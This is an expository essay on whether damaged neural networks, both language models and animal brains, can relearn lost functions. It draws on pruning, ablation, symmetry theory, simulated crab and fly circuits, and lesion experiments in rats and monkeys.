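# Whether a neural network can relearn a function after its internal structure is disrupted

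## What it means for a network to recover a function

When a brain or an artificial neural network loses part of its structure, it often loses an ability too, and sometimes the ability comes back. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted whole layers from Llama, a language model (a network trained to continue text) made by Meta. This reduced its score on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths word problems, from 79.3% to 0.9%. They then trained the cut model on solutions that the intact model had written to separate practice problems, and its score rose to a peak of 51.5%.

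The removed layers were never put back, so either the remaining layers could already perform much of the task or the extra training taught them to. The score alone is not enough to tell which. The same problem arises when a stroke patient regains the use of an arm. In both cases, the function is what the system does, defined as a mapping from inputs to outputs and measured on a named task. Recovery is the return of performance after damage, whatever caused that return. The question is when, how and how completely a network can regain a function after such a loss, and what its success implies for the claim that the lost structure was essential.

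### Units, connections, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made of many small ones, called units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. For example, if the inputs are 3 and 2 and the weights are 0.5 and −1, the sum is −0.5. A common rule changes negative sums to zero, so a unit using that rule would output 0. A connection carries one unit's output to another unit, and the weight is the strength of that connection. Most networks arrange their units in layers, with each layer working on the output of the layer before.

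Training sets the weights, which start at random values. The network produces an output for an example, and a formula scores the error. An algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error, and makes those small changes before moving on to the next example. After training, the weights usually stay fixed while people use the network. The network's configuration is its arrangement of units, connections and weights at any moment.

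In a brain the units are neurons and the connections are synapses. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) attribute most of the cortex's capacity for change to the strengthening and weakening of existing synapses. Hebbian plasticity strengthens a synapse when the neurons it connects are active together. Homeostatic plasticity adjusts a neuron's responsiveness so that its activity stays near its usual level.

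The causes of recovery are much easier to separate in artificial networks than in animals or patients, because a researcher can freeze an artificial network's weights, save a copy, and inflict the same damage on identical networks as often as needed. A brain cannot be copied, and it keeps changing even when no one is training it. The term "lesion" is used for both, meaning lasting damage to part of a brain or the permanent removal of part of an artificial network. An ablation removes or overwrites a component of an artificial network to see what changes. Engineers call it pruning when they delete parts to make a model smaller, and they call the short retraining that follows healing.

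### Four explanations of a restored score

The function may never have needed the lost part. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three language models, they found that a few layers, including early ones in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, made little difference. If a part is unneeded, performance should hold on the first test after its loss, before any retraining. *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing* (Kawai, Markman and colleagues, 2015) reports this in rats that had learned a precisely timed sequence of movements. After losing their motor cortex, a region long thought to direct such skills, the rats performed the sequence in its old form on their first day back in training.

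That first day came five to ten days after surgery, however, and the brain could have changed in that time. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, used the same kind of task, in which a rat must press a lever twice about 700 milliseconds apart. They silenced a small part of motor cortex with a drug and tested the rats immediately. Performance fell sharply. One of these rats later lost its motor cortex permanently, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before, so a late test alone would have missed the disruption.

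Removing a single part also can't distinguish a part that has a working duplicate from one that does nothing. Removing the suspected duplicate as well can tell them apart. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes eye-movement areas where losing one causes a temporary deficit and losing both causes a lasting one.

A second possibility is immediate adjustment, in which the remaining components behave differently once a part is removed, without further training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The weights had not changed, so relearning could not be the cause. This effect is usually called self-repair, and detecting it requires measuring what each surviving component contributes before and after the ablation. The name may be misleading, however. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu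 (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating components were already opposing the ablated one in the intact model, and that removing it only releases them.

Brains adjust more slowly, over hours or days, but they too can adjust without practice. Otchy and colleagues destroyed an area called Nif on both sides of the brain in zebra finches, which learn one courtship song and repeat it for life. The birds were silent for two days and then sang much as before. Recordings from other finches, with Nif destroyed on only one side, showed the course of recovery. Activity in a song area that receives input from Nif was disrupted immediately, and some of the song broke down within hours. Both returned to their earlier form over the next few days. The choice of skill matters in these experiments because a rat cannot avoid walking after an operation, so practice might explain why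 its walking improves. With a skill such as pressing a lever, experimenters can prevent practice by taking the lever away.

Relearning depends on practice or training, which changes the connections. Performance rises with training and stays low without it, as it did in the pruned Llama. A rising score does not show how much the network relearned and how much it learned anew, but training a fresh network for comparison can. *Small LLMs* (2026) compared pruned and retrained models with models trained from scratch on as much text as the pruned ones had seen in total, before and after pruning. The fresh models overtook those that had undergone coarse cuts, while models that had lost scattered individual weights kept an advantage on most tests. This comparison is hard on the pruned models, because the fresh ones also get the equivalent of the original training. To test what survived the damage,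 the fresh network should receive only the retraining data. Even without that experiment, it is fairly clear that the pruned Llama kept some of what it had learned, since a network with random weights could hardly learn English and arithmetic from a few thousand maths problems.

In behavioural compensation, the system reaches the same goal by a different method. Caronni, Amadei and colleagues (2026), in *How deep is your recovery?*, give the example of a stroke patient asked to move a glass. A patient who uses the unaffected arm passes a test of whether the glass was moved. A patient who uses the affected arm may still compensate by leaning the trunk forward instead of straightening the elbow. In that case the hand's accuracy has recovered, but the elbow's movement has not. Caronni and colleagues conclude that a claim of "recovery" must specify both a task and a level of measurement, and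 that at the level of individual neurons any recovery from a stable lesion is compensation, since the dead cells do not return.

Detecting compensation therefore requires repeated records of the movement itself, such as joint angles and hand paths. *Quantifying Quality of Reaching Movements Longitudinally Post-Stroke* reviewed 32 studies that had tracked patients' reaching movements, and none of them explicitly addressed the distinction between recovery and compensation. A language model could also compensate, by writing out the working for a sum it used to do in one step. Shrestha and colleagues prevented this by testing 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and scoring only the first piece of text in the answer. Accuracy still dropped substantially when they removed layers near the middle of Llama, so the loss was in the arithmetic itself.

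### Retention and savings

Retention is a damaged or healed network's score divided by its score before damage. For Llama on GSM8K, it was 0.9 / 79.3, or about 1%, after the cut and 51.5 / 79.3, or about 65%, after healing. Retention is hard to compare across tests because guessing inflates it on some more than others. If an intact model scores 80% on a test with two options per question, a ruined model that picks at random scores 50% and so "retains" 62.5%. On GSM8K, where the model must produce the answer, guessing adds almost nothing to the score. Shrestha and colleagues report that, in experiments with more general retraining data, Llama retained nearly 90% on tests with fixed options and 63.4% on tests that require written answers. Some of that gap probably comes from guessing.

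Savings measure how much faster relearning is than first learning. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced the measure in 1885, and Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write it as

Q = (L − Lₜ) / L

where L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn something and Lₜ the amount needed to relearn it after a delay t. In Murre and Dros's *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (2015), lists took 31.22 repetitions on average to learn and 21.33 to relearn a day later. The savings are (31.22 − 21.33) / 31.22, or about 0.32. Zero would mean that relearning took as long as learning had.

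Murre and Chessa show why savings can measure how much of a memory survived. If memory strength grows in proportion to study time and a fraction f of it remains after the delay, relearning has to supply only the missing fraction. Relearning therefore takes (1 − f) × L, where L is the original learning time, and the savings equal f. If strength does not grow in proportion to study time, savings of 0.4 still indicate that something survived, but not necessarily twice as much as savings of 0.2.

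Savings can also come from general experience with this type of task, so experiments need a separate control for it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech-recognition networks on one language and then on another until they had lost the first. The networks relearned the lost language 14% faster than networks that had never been trained on it, and they still had an advantage over networks first trained on a related language. Replacing their earliest layers with those of a network without that history removed a significant part of the advantage. This result concerns forgetting, since later training had overwritten the language and no part of the network was missing, but the same controls would work after a lesion.

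### Three criteria for reorganisation

Neuroscientists often explain recovery by saying that surviving tissue "took over" the lost function. Makin and Krakauer set three conditions for calling this reorganisation. The area must have a new input, or a new output for motor areas. It must perform a new computation, one the same area does not perform in a normal animal. And behaviour must depend on both.

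An experiment on mice illustrates what falls short of recovering a function. The mouse cortex contains a separate patch, or barrel, for each whisker. After a small stroke destroyed one barrel, researchers looked in the neighbouring barrels for neurons that had switched to the whisker it had served, but the number responding to that whisker had not increased. Some neighbouring neurons had responded to it all along, and their responses grew stronger once the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mouse to rely on it. This is latent capacity, an ability that the tissue had before the damage.

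In a harder case, surgeons rerouted signals from the eye into the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets. The auditory cortex then received a new input and developed a map of visual orientations like the one in visual cortex, which looks like a new computation. The ferrets could respond to light through this pathway, and they largely lost the ability when researchers destroyed the rewired area. Makin and Krakauer accept these findings but still don't call the change reorganisation. Detecting a light does not require an orientation map, so the experiment did not show that behaviour relied on the new computation. They also make the much larger claim that reorganisation does not exist as a distinct process. The three criteria are useful without that claim, and they are easier to apply to a retrained artificial network, because researchers can check a saved copy of the original to see exactly what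 each layer used to compute.

### Four meanings of "essential"

Calling a structure essential to a function may mean that this particular system needs it now. To test this, researchers remove the structure and measure performance immediately, without retraining. The deleted Llama layers were essential in this sense to solving maths problems. The result applies only to the task tested. Single-layer removals that ruined performance in mathematics and coding often left summarising almost unaffected. *The role of motor cortex in motor sequence execution* (Mizes, Lindsey and colleagues, 2024) found that whether rats need motor cortex to perform a sequence depends on how flexible the sequence has to be. The result also applies only to the time of testing, as the experiments that briefly silenced rats' motor cortex showed.

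A structure may instead be needed to learn the function, which researchers can test by removing it before training. Rats that lost their motor cortex before training never learned a skill that already-trained rats kept after losing theirs. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) traced this to particular pathways into the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Silencing the neurons that run from motor cortex to the striatum prevented learning but did not affect a skill already learned. Silencing those that run to the striatum from the thalamus, another deep structure, disrupted the learned skill and stopped the rats from relearning it.

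Artificial networks have similar scaffolds, though these often help learning without being necessary for it. Many language models, for example, receive signals called positional embeddings that mark each word's place in the text. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with these signals for 14,000 steps and without them for 2,000 more. It performed as well as a model that kept them throughout and better than one that never had them, though that model still learned. In *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) reports that an added computation raised the number of small networks solving a memory task from 3 in 16 to 9 in 16, and could then be phased out during training. However, reducing the learning rate more slowly, without the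 added computation, raised the number to 11 in 16.

A third claim is that any network with this architecture, or general design, needs the structure. Testing one trained network cannot establish this, because another network of the same design may depend on different parts. Shrestha and colleagues found that the layers that did the most harm when removed were in different places in different model families. The proper test is to train or retrain several networks without the structure until each stops improving. Incomplete recovery is only weak evidence that the architecture needs the structure. The 28 points that Llama failed to regain might reflect the missing layers or too little retraining, and Shrestha and colleagues do not conclude that full recovery is impossible. Success is stronger evidence that the structure is unnecessary. For example, language models can learn without positional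 embeddings, so the architecture does not need them.

The broadest claim is that anything that performs the function needs the structure, whatever its design. If true, this implies that every system of a given architecture needs the structure, as does each particular system, but these narrower claims do not imply the broad one. A single system that does the task without the structure refutes the broad claim. This connects recovery to what philosophers call multiple realization, in which relevantly different physical structures produce the same kind of function. No number of failed recoveries could prove the claim, so support would have to come from the function itself. A rat that must wait 700 milliseconds between two presses needs some process that keeps time, and so would a machine set the same task, but the task does not determine what that process is made of.

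## What theory says about different structures computing the same function

A network can relearn a function without regaining its original structure only if some other configuration also computes that function. For small artificial networks, mathematicians can often prove whether such a configuration exists, and there are usually many. A damaged network must still reach one of them, and two examples small enough to work by hand show how it can succeed or fail.

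### Swapping, rescaling and spare units

In a network with one hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output, swapping two hidden units along with their incoming and outgoing weights does not change the result, because the output unit adds the same numbers in a different order. Ten hidden units have 3,628,800 possible orderings. Mathematicians call this kind of swap a symmetry, a change that alters the network's configuration but not its function.

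*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes many other changes to a network's weights that preserve its function. A ReLU unit, which changes negative sums to zero, can be rescaled by doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it. With tanh, an S-shaped curve, flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit also leaves the function unchanged. So does swapping whole attention heads in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Attention heads are the components that bring in information from other words.

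These symmetries help little after a lesion, because they rearrange a network's units without reducing the number it needs. Spare units help more. A network is overparameterized if it has more weights than its function requires. One of its units may have an outgoing weight of zero, so removing that unit doesn't change the function. Two others may be exact copies. Only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output, so either could replace both if its outgoing weight were set to that sum. This surplus is one reason engineers can prune language models.

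Spare units also connect configurations that would otherwise be isolated. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, consider the smallest network that can do its task perfectly, whose perfect configurations are all reorderings of one another. The weights cannot change gradually from one of these configurations to another without causing errors along the way, but adding one unit to each layer connects them all. The extra unit can become a copy of unit A and take over its outgoing weight. A can then do the same for unit B, and so on until A and B have swapped positions, without the output changing at any point.

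If a network has no redundant units, its function sometimes determines its weights almost completely. Under certain conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function must have the same weights, apart from reordering and sign flips. But Zhao and colleagues describe ReLU networks that compute the same function with weights that differ in ways neither reordering nor rescaling explains.

### Equal outputs, unequal fragility

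Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work out the full set of equivalent configurations for a linear network with two layers of weights. Its units only multiply and add, so the output is

y = W₂W₁x

where x is the input, W₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights out of it. Only the product W₂W₁ affects the output. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the activity of every hidden unit and leaves the product alone. The hidden activity can therefore look like almost anything. In a ReLU network trained to recognise handwritten digits, Braun and colleagues rearranged the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it formed a picture of two elephants, and the network still gave every training image the same label as before.

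Networks that compute the same function can differ greatly in how well they withstand disturbances to their weights. For example, a network with one hidden unit that has incoming weight w and outgoing weight a might output a × w × x. Network A has both weights at about 1.41, and network B has w = 0.1 and a = 20, so both compute 2x. If small random errors with variance σ² disturb each weight, the variance of the output at x = 1 is roughly (a² + w²)σ², which is 4σ² for A and 400σ² for B. Noise in the input affects both equally, since both double it.

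Braun and colleagues prove that, among perfectly trained linear networks, those most robust to noise in the weights have the smallest hidden activity and outgoing weights, so their hidden activity reflects the structure of the task. Robustness to input noise does not constrain hidden activity in this way. In the digit networks, rescaling units or adding spare ones did not change the function but made errors grow faster once the weights became noisy. A lesion is not random noise, but here too, testing two intact networks on their task cannot show which would suffer more from damage.

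It also can't show which network would relearn faster. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes a training method that moves a network to an equivalent configuration because the gradient, the set of corrections that training makes to the weights, is different there. In networks A and B, training corrects a and w each in proportion to the other. For the same error and learning rate, one small step therefore changes the product a × w about 100 times as much in B as in A, so B might learn a new target much faster, or overshoot it.

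### Restoring 2x with half the units

Suppose a network has two hidden units that each copy the input x, and an output unit that adds them with weights of 1. The output is x + x = 2x. If the network loses one hidden unit, the output is only x.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, begin with a simple training rule, the delta rule, which changes a weight by

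learning rate × (target − output) × input to that weight.

The surviving output weight starts at 1. The network trains on x = 1, where the target is 2, with a learning rate of 0.5. Each step raises the weight by half the remaining error, so the weight goes 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, reaching 1.999 after ten steps. Because the output is always the weight times x, training on this one example restores the function for every x. The restored network computes 2x with one unit and a weight of 2, while the original used two units with weights of 1.

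Small changes to the set-up prevent this recovery. If the lesion removes both hidden units, no path carries x to the output, so adjusting the weights cannot restore the function. If every training example has x = 0, the correction is always zero. If the learning rate is 2, the weight alternates between 1 and 3 and never reaches the correct value of 2.

### When no weights will do

Exclusive-or (XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute it with threshold units, which output 1 if the weighted sum of their inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In one such network, two hidden units each receive both inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on when at least one input is on (OR). The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both are on (AND). The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and is connected only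 to the hidden units, with a weight of 1 from the OR unit and −1 from the AND unit.

| Inputs | OR unit | AND unit | Sum at output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting the AND unit leaves the output dependent on a single hidden unit that is either on or off, so that unit would have to separate the two mixed inputs from the two matching ones by itself. If its weights are w₁ and w₂ and its threshold is θ, turning on for both mixed inputs requires w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Staying off for 0, 0 requires θ ≥ 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, so the unit wrongly turns on for 1, 1. Making it turn on for the matching inputs instead leads to the same kind of contradiction. Since no weights work, no training method can restore XOR in this network, which can get at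 most three of the four cases right.

Adding direct links from the inputs to the output lets the network recover without replacing the lost unit. If the surviving OR unit's weight to the output is 2 and each direct link has a weight of −1, the sums for the four cases are 0, 1, 1 and 0, as before. If the AND unit had survived instead, direct links of +1 and a weight of −2 from the AND unit would give the same sums, which is the solution Rumelhart and colleagues draw. In either case only the weights into the output unit have to change, and they note that an older rule, the perceptron procedure, is certain to find a solution for such problems.

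Recovery therefore requires enough remaining capacity, a path that carries the relevant information, and a learning rule that finds the solution. Capacity and paths can partly substitute for each other, as the direct links did for the missing unit. How much capacity is enough depends on the function. Computing 2x requires one hidden unit, however many the network started with. According to Rumelhart and colleagues, a network without direct links needs at least N hidden units to decide whether a string of N ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones.

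The learning rule can fail even when a solution exists. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on XOR hundreds of times, using smooth units because a threshold gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Two runs got stuck, both in networks with two hidden units and no direct links from input to output, a design that had solved the problem on other runs. In the stuck run whose weights they print, the output stayed at 0.5 for two of the four cases, and further training made the weights larger without improving the answers. Raising the learning rate got the network out of this state. They also point out that if all weights start out equal, the hidden units receive identical corrections and can never learn different functions. Extra hidden units sped up learning, from about 245 presentations with two units to about 120 with 32, so a lesion that leaves just enough capacity could still slow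 relearning.

A retrained network may also reach a different solution from its original one. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights and obtained six different two-unit solutions. These fell into two families that agree on the four XOR cases but give different outputs for inputs in between, so the families don't compute quite the same function.

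Theiss and colleagues also prove a limit on this variety. For a fixed function, some features are essential, such as the line along which a ReLU unit switches on. Every version of the network that symmetries can produce must have at least one unit representing each essential feature. Spare units can add other features but cannot replace the essential ones. If a lesion removes every unit that represents a particular essential feature, retraining has to rebuild that feature or find a solution that the known symmetries do not cover. Theiss and colleagues do not rule out such solutions, and their proof covers networks with one hidden layer.

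### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

Biologists use "degeneracy" to mean the ability of different structures to perform the same function, and philosophers have adopted the term in arguments about multiple realization. A standard example is the pyloric rhythm of crabs and lobsters. A small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach produces this rhythm, with three groups firing bursts in a fixed order.

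Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated the circuit with one model neuron for each group and seven synapses between them. They gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from absent to very strong, and chose five or six versions of each neuron. They simulated all 20,250,000 combinations, and about 20% produced bursts in the right order. They then required 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to fall within the range they had recorded from 99 lobsters. That left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

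The successful circuits had little in common. They included every combination of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged in strength from absent to the maximum. The seventh, from the second group in the firing order to the third, was almost always weak, as it is in real animals. So a circuit can produce the normal rhythm without any given one of those six synapses if the rest of the circuit is suited to its absence. This does not show that a working circuit could lose one of them and still produce the rhythm.

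The 2.2% is the share of simulated combinations that produced a normal rhythm, not the chance that a damaged circuit recovers. It depends on which strengths Prinz and colleagues chose to simulate. Most of the combinations, the other 97.8%, did not produce a normal rhythm.

Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of simulations can show how real circuits are built. Measurements support at least part of what the simulations suggest. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, reports that many parameters important to the circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals. She and her colleagues exposed crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the circuits coped well with large changes, but extreme changes made the rhythm collapse and revealed differences between circuits that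 weren't visible in their normal performance.

Later models suggest that the effect of a disruption depends greatly on which parameters change. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) calculated how strongly the rhythm of a crab circuit responds to different combinations of parameter changes. The sensitivities spanned an enormous range, from combinations that hardly affect the rhythm to ones in which tiny changes disrupt it. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) found that the rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own electrical properties. Two lesions of equal size could therefore have very different effects.

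### Transplanting settings between fly brains

A fruit fly tracks which way it is facing with a ring-like circuit in which a single patch of activity moves around as the fly turns. The circuit can hold a heading even in darkness, because the patch persists. Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction Differences Rival Individual Differences in the Fly Compass Connectome*, built artificial networks from wiring maps of this circuit in four flies. Each network had 409 to 434 units, connected as in one of the flies. Training set the weights into and out of the circuit, and gains that scale the strength of a unit's outgoing connections, but could not add connections.

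The networks received a heading for five steps and then had to hold it for 40. Thirty-six of the 40 networks learned the task, with errors of 0.3° to 1.6°. Yad and Nabila then moved each network's trained settings onto the wiring of the other flies, matching neuron to neuron. The median error for each pair of flies was between 82° and 92°; random guessing gives 90°.

The trained networks tolerated almost no change, so their results don't show that each fly's wiring needs its own solution. Raising or lowering all the weights by just 1% increased the error to between 10° and 28°. To hold a heading, the network's activity must keep its position on the ring from one step to the next without sliding or fading. A quantity multiplied by 0.99 at each step, instead of exactly 1, falls to 67% of its original value after 40 steps. Settings tuned this finely would fail on any wiring that differed noticeably,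 and they did fail on a second version of the same fly's map that included more of its weak connections.

Yad and Nabila next tested how much a little retraining could repair. They used networks trained with random noise. The noise made the networks less fragile but raised the error on their own wiring to about 12°. After each transplant, they retrained about 30 gains, one for each cell type, and froze everything else.

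| Difference between the two wiring maps | Median error before refitting | After refitting | Share below 30° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same fly, weak connections included or left out | 45° | 8° | 92% |
| Same fly, different software for finding synapses | 83° | 61° | 33% |
| Different flies | 88° | 57° | 21% |

Refitting repaired only small differences in wiring. Yet all four flies' maps can support the task almost perfectly, since networks trained on them from the start had errors of about 1°. The wiring behind the poor results in the lower rows therefore had a solution, but adjusting thirty gains from a borrowed starting point was usually not enough to reach it. The experiment does not show whether retraining all the settings would have been enough.

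The real wiring was not necessary for the task either. In a pilot experiment, Yad and Nabila randomly moved 70% of the connections in one fly's map, while keeping each neuron's number of connections the same. All six networks trained on this shuffled wiring held a heading, with errors of 1.0° to 4.9° after 40 steps, compared with 0.6° to 1.2° for the four successful networks with real wiring. Their activity followed a distorted loop instead of a round ring, so they reached a similar result by a somewhat different mechanism. They were just as fragile, with errors of about 8° to 24° after a 1% change in the weights. Shuffling only 25% of the connections gave worse results, with errors of 3.6° to 8.9°, so performance did not consistently decline as the wiring became less like a fly's.

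However, these networks had an easier task than a real compass, which must also update the heading as the fly turns. Yad and Nabila did not test this. They also trained each shuffled network from scratch, which shows that another structure can learn the task, but not that a circuit could relearn it after its connections were shuffled.

### From an available solution to a recovery

Proofs and simulations of this kind show that a solution exists, but not that a damaged system will reach it. Braun and colleagues state that their analysis ignores how a network might arrive at any particular solution. Whether a network reaches a solution can depend on where it starts. The four fly networks that failed to learn had the same wiring as others that succeeded, and differed from them only in their random starting conditions. A lesion also sets the starting point for relearning, and the network may fail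 to reach a solution from there.

The brain's learning rule is also uncertain. Gradient descent corrects every weight using the error of the whole network, whereas a neuron may have access only to its own activity and that of its neighbours. Prinz and colleagues ask whether neurons that each regulate themselves could keep a circuit's rhythm stable, or whether the animal also needs to monitor the circuit's output, for example through feedback from the muscles. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026) examines the same question in model circuits. Across its successful circuits, seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range, so a rule that returned each neuron to one fixed setting would rule out most of those circuits.

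A proof that no solution exists holds for every learning rule, but only for the network design it assumes. For example, the network could not relearn XOR until it gained direct links. Engineers can list every connection an artificial network is allowed to have, but nobody has such a list for an injured brain, which may strengthen weak existing pathways or send information by a longer route. For the brain, therefore, only experiments can show which losses are permanent.

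## Removing or silencing parts of animal brains

In the 1920s the American psychologist Karl Lashley tried to find where a rat's brain stores what it has learned. He trained rats to run a maze, destroyed part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and tested them again once they had healed. He operated on other rats before they learned the maze. Lashley found no spot where a small lesion erased the maze habit, as it should have if the habit were stored in one place. In *Brain Mechanisms and Intelligence* (1929), he reported that rats made more errors the more cortex they had lost, especially in difficult mazes, and that it mattered little which part was missing.

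Lashley drew two principles from these results. Equipotentiality is the apparent capacity of any intact part of an area to carry out the functions of the destroyed parts. Mass action means that a complex function becomes less efficient in proportion to the amount of tissue lost, regardless of which tissue it is. He did not think all brain tissue was interchangeable, however, and accepted that the senses, for instance, have their own areas.

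Critics objected that a rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell and the feel of its own movements. Suppose that sight, touch and smell each depend on a separate patch of cortex, and that losing any one patch adds ten errors, so losing all three adds thirty. Errors would then rise with the size of the lesion and hardly depend on its location, as Lashley found, even though no patch can take over another's function.

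Lashley later answered this objection by removing the visual cortex of blind rats. The rats lost the maze habit, which should not have happened if the area helped only with seeing the maze. The visual cortex therefore seems to do more than process sight, although this result does not show that another part of the cortex could replace it.

The objection does not apply to telling a bright alley from a dark one, which depends on sight alone. Lashley's rats learned to choose the lighted alley, lost the habit when he removed the visual cortex, and relearned it in about as many trials as they had first needed, so their savings on Ebbinghaus's measure were close to zero. Rats that lost the visual cortex before any training also learned the task at a normal rate. Rats that had learned with a visual cortex therefore needed it to perform the habit, but rats without one could learn by another route,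 probably through visual pathways below the cortex. However, rats without a visual cortex do not regain the ability to tell detailed patterns apart.

### Retraining after a small stroke

Lashley could show that a rat had relearned a habit, but not which tissue had changed. In *Neural Substrates for the Effects of Rehabilitative Training on Motor Recovery After Ischemic Infarct* (1996), Nudo, Wise and colleagues looked for such changes in squirrel monkeys. They mapped the hand area of motor cortex by passing a weak current through a fine electrode at many points and noting which part of the body moved. They then caused a small stroke that destroyed part of this area.

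In earlier work, monkeys that had a similar stroke but no retraining also lost hand territory in the surviving cortex next to the damage. The monkeys that practised skilled hand movements kept this territory. In some of them, the hand area spread to points that had previously controlled the elbow or shoulder, and their skilled use of the hand returned.

The maps changed alongside the recovery, but this does not show that the new maps caused it. To test that, researchers would have to silence the new hand territory and see whether the recovered skill disappeared. The mapping method can also exaggerate a change, because it gives each point a single label. If stimulating a point can move both the elbow and a finger, a slight shift in the balance between them can change its label from "elbow" to "finger", even though both connections already existed. Makin and Krakauer blame such "winner-takes-all"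 maps for many mistaken reports of reorganisation.

Movement alone does not seem to enlarge the hand area. *Recovery after brain injury* describes an experiment in which monkeys took food pellets from wells of different sizes. The finger maps did not expand in monkeys that used only the largest well, which allowed the grasp they use when feeding in their cages. The maps did expand in monkeys that used only the smallest well, where they had to learn to work with one or two fingers. Practising an existing movement may therefore change the cortex less than learning a new one, at least in these uninjured animals.

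The mouse whisker experiment avoided the labelling problem by counting individual neurons. The table shows the researchers' findings for the barrels next to the destroyed one, as Makin and Krakauer report them.

| Stage | Neurons responding to the lost barrel's whisker | Strength of their responses |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after the stroke | Fewer than before | Weaker |
| After recovery with all whiskers in place | Back to the original share | Still weak |
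| After researchers plucked the other whiskers | No new recruits | Restored and strengthened |

The number of responsive neurons fell at first and then recovered, so a researcher who began counting just after the stroke might have mistaken the recovery for recruitment of other neurons.

Researchers removed a few cells from a network that processes sound. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain Adapts to Neuron Loss Through Rapid Rewiring*, the network's activity patterns became unstable at first, but very similar patterns formed again within days. Neurons that the sounds had not previously activated took the place of the lost ones. This differs from the whisker result, perhaps because the stroke destroyed a whole barrel, while the sound experiment removed only a few cells. It still might not be reorganisation in Makin and Krakauer's sense. A neuron can receive signals about a sound that are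 too weak to make it fire, and if those signals were strengthened, it would appear newly recruited.

Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute reported that mice recovered better from a brain injury when they used the affected ability immediately than when they rested. Randy Bruno, the study's senior author, called this "completely unexpected", since doctors usually consider long rest important after such an injury.

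### A skill that outlasts motor cortex

The timed lever-press task lets researchers test whether an animal has kept its original skill or found a new way to earn the reward. Harvard Gazette's *Creatures of habit* (2015) reports that the rats first received water for a wide range of intervals between the two presses, and that the range gradually narrowed around 700 milliseconds. Over 10,000 to 15,000 trials, each rat developed its own routine to fill the time, such as scratching the wall or moving a paw as if spinning a record. Many different routines would earn the water, so a rat that relearned the task from the beginning would be unlikely to arrive at its old one.

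Kawai and colleagues removed motor cortex on one side of the brain and then on the other. For comparison, the rats also had a ten-day break with no operation. Ölveczky (2015), in *Neural circuits underlying motor skill learning and execution*, reported that the lesions had a significant effect on only one of 11 rats. The others kept their timing and their individual movements. This is much stronger evidence against behavioural compensation than a preserved success rate would have been, because compensation would probably have changed the movements.

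The result was very different when the operation came before training. Ölveczky compared 11 rats without motor cortex with 15 intact ones. At first the two groups pressed the lever in much the same way, so the lesioned rats could still press it. The intact rats' intervals became more consistent with practice, but the lesioned rats' remained highly variable even after months of training.

Ölveczky proposes that motor cortex acts as a "tutor" for circuits deeper in the brain, which can then perform the skill on their own. Results from the striatum, one of these deeper structures, fit this account. Wolff and colleagues removed different parts of it from rats before training. None of the rats that lost the outer part, the dorsolateral striatum, reached the required standard after 30,000 trials, and some still failed after more than 60,000. They did not even learn to distinguish the pause between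 the two presses from the longer pause between attempts. Rats that lost the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum did learn the task, so the failure was not due to brain damage in general.

Lashley's rats, by contrast, could learn to choose the bright alley without visual cortex, but rats that had learned with it intact lost the habit when it was removed. Performing a skill can therefore require a region that was not needed to learn it.

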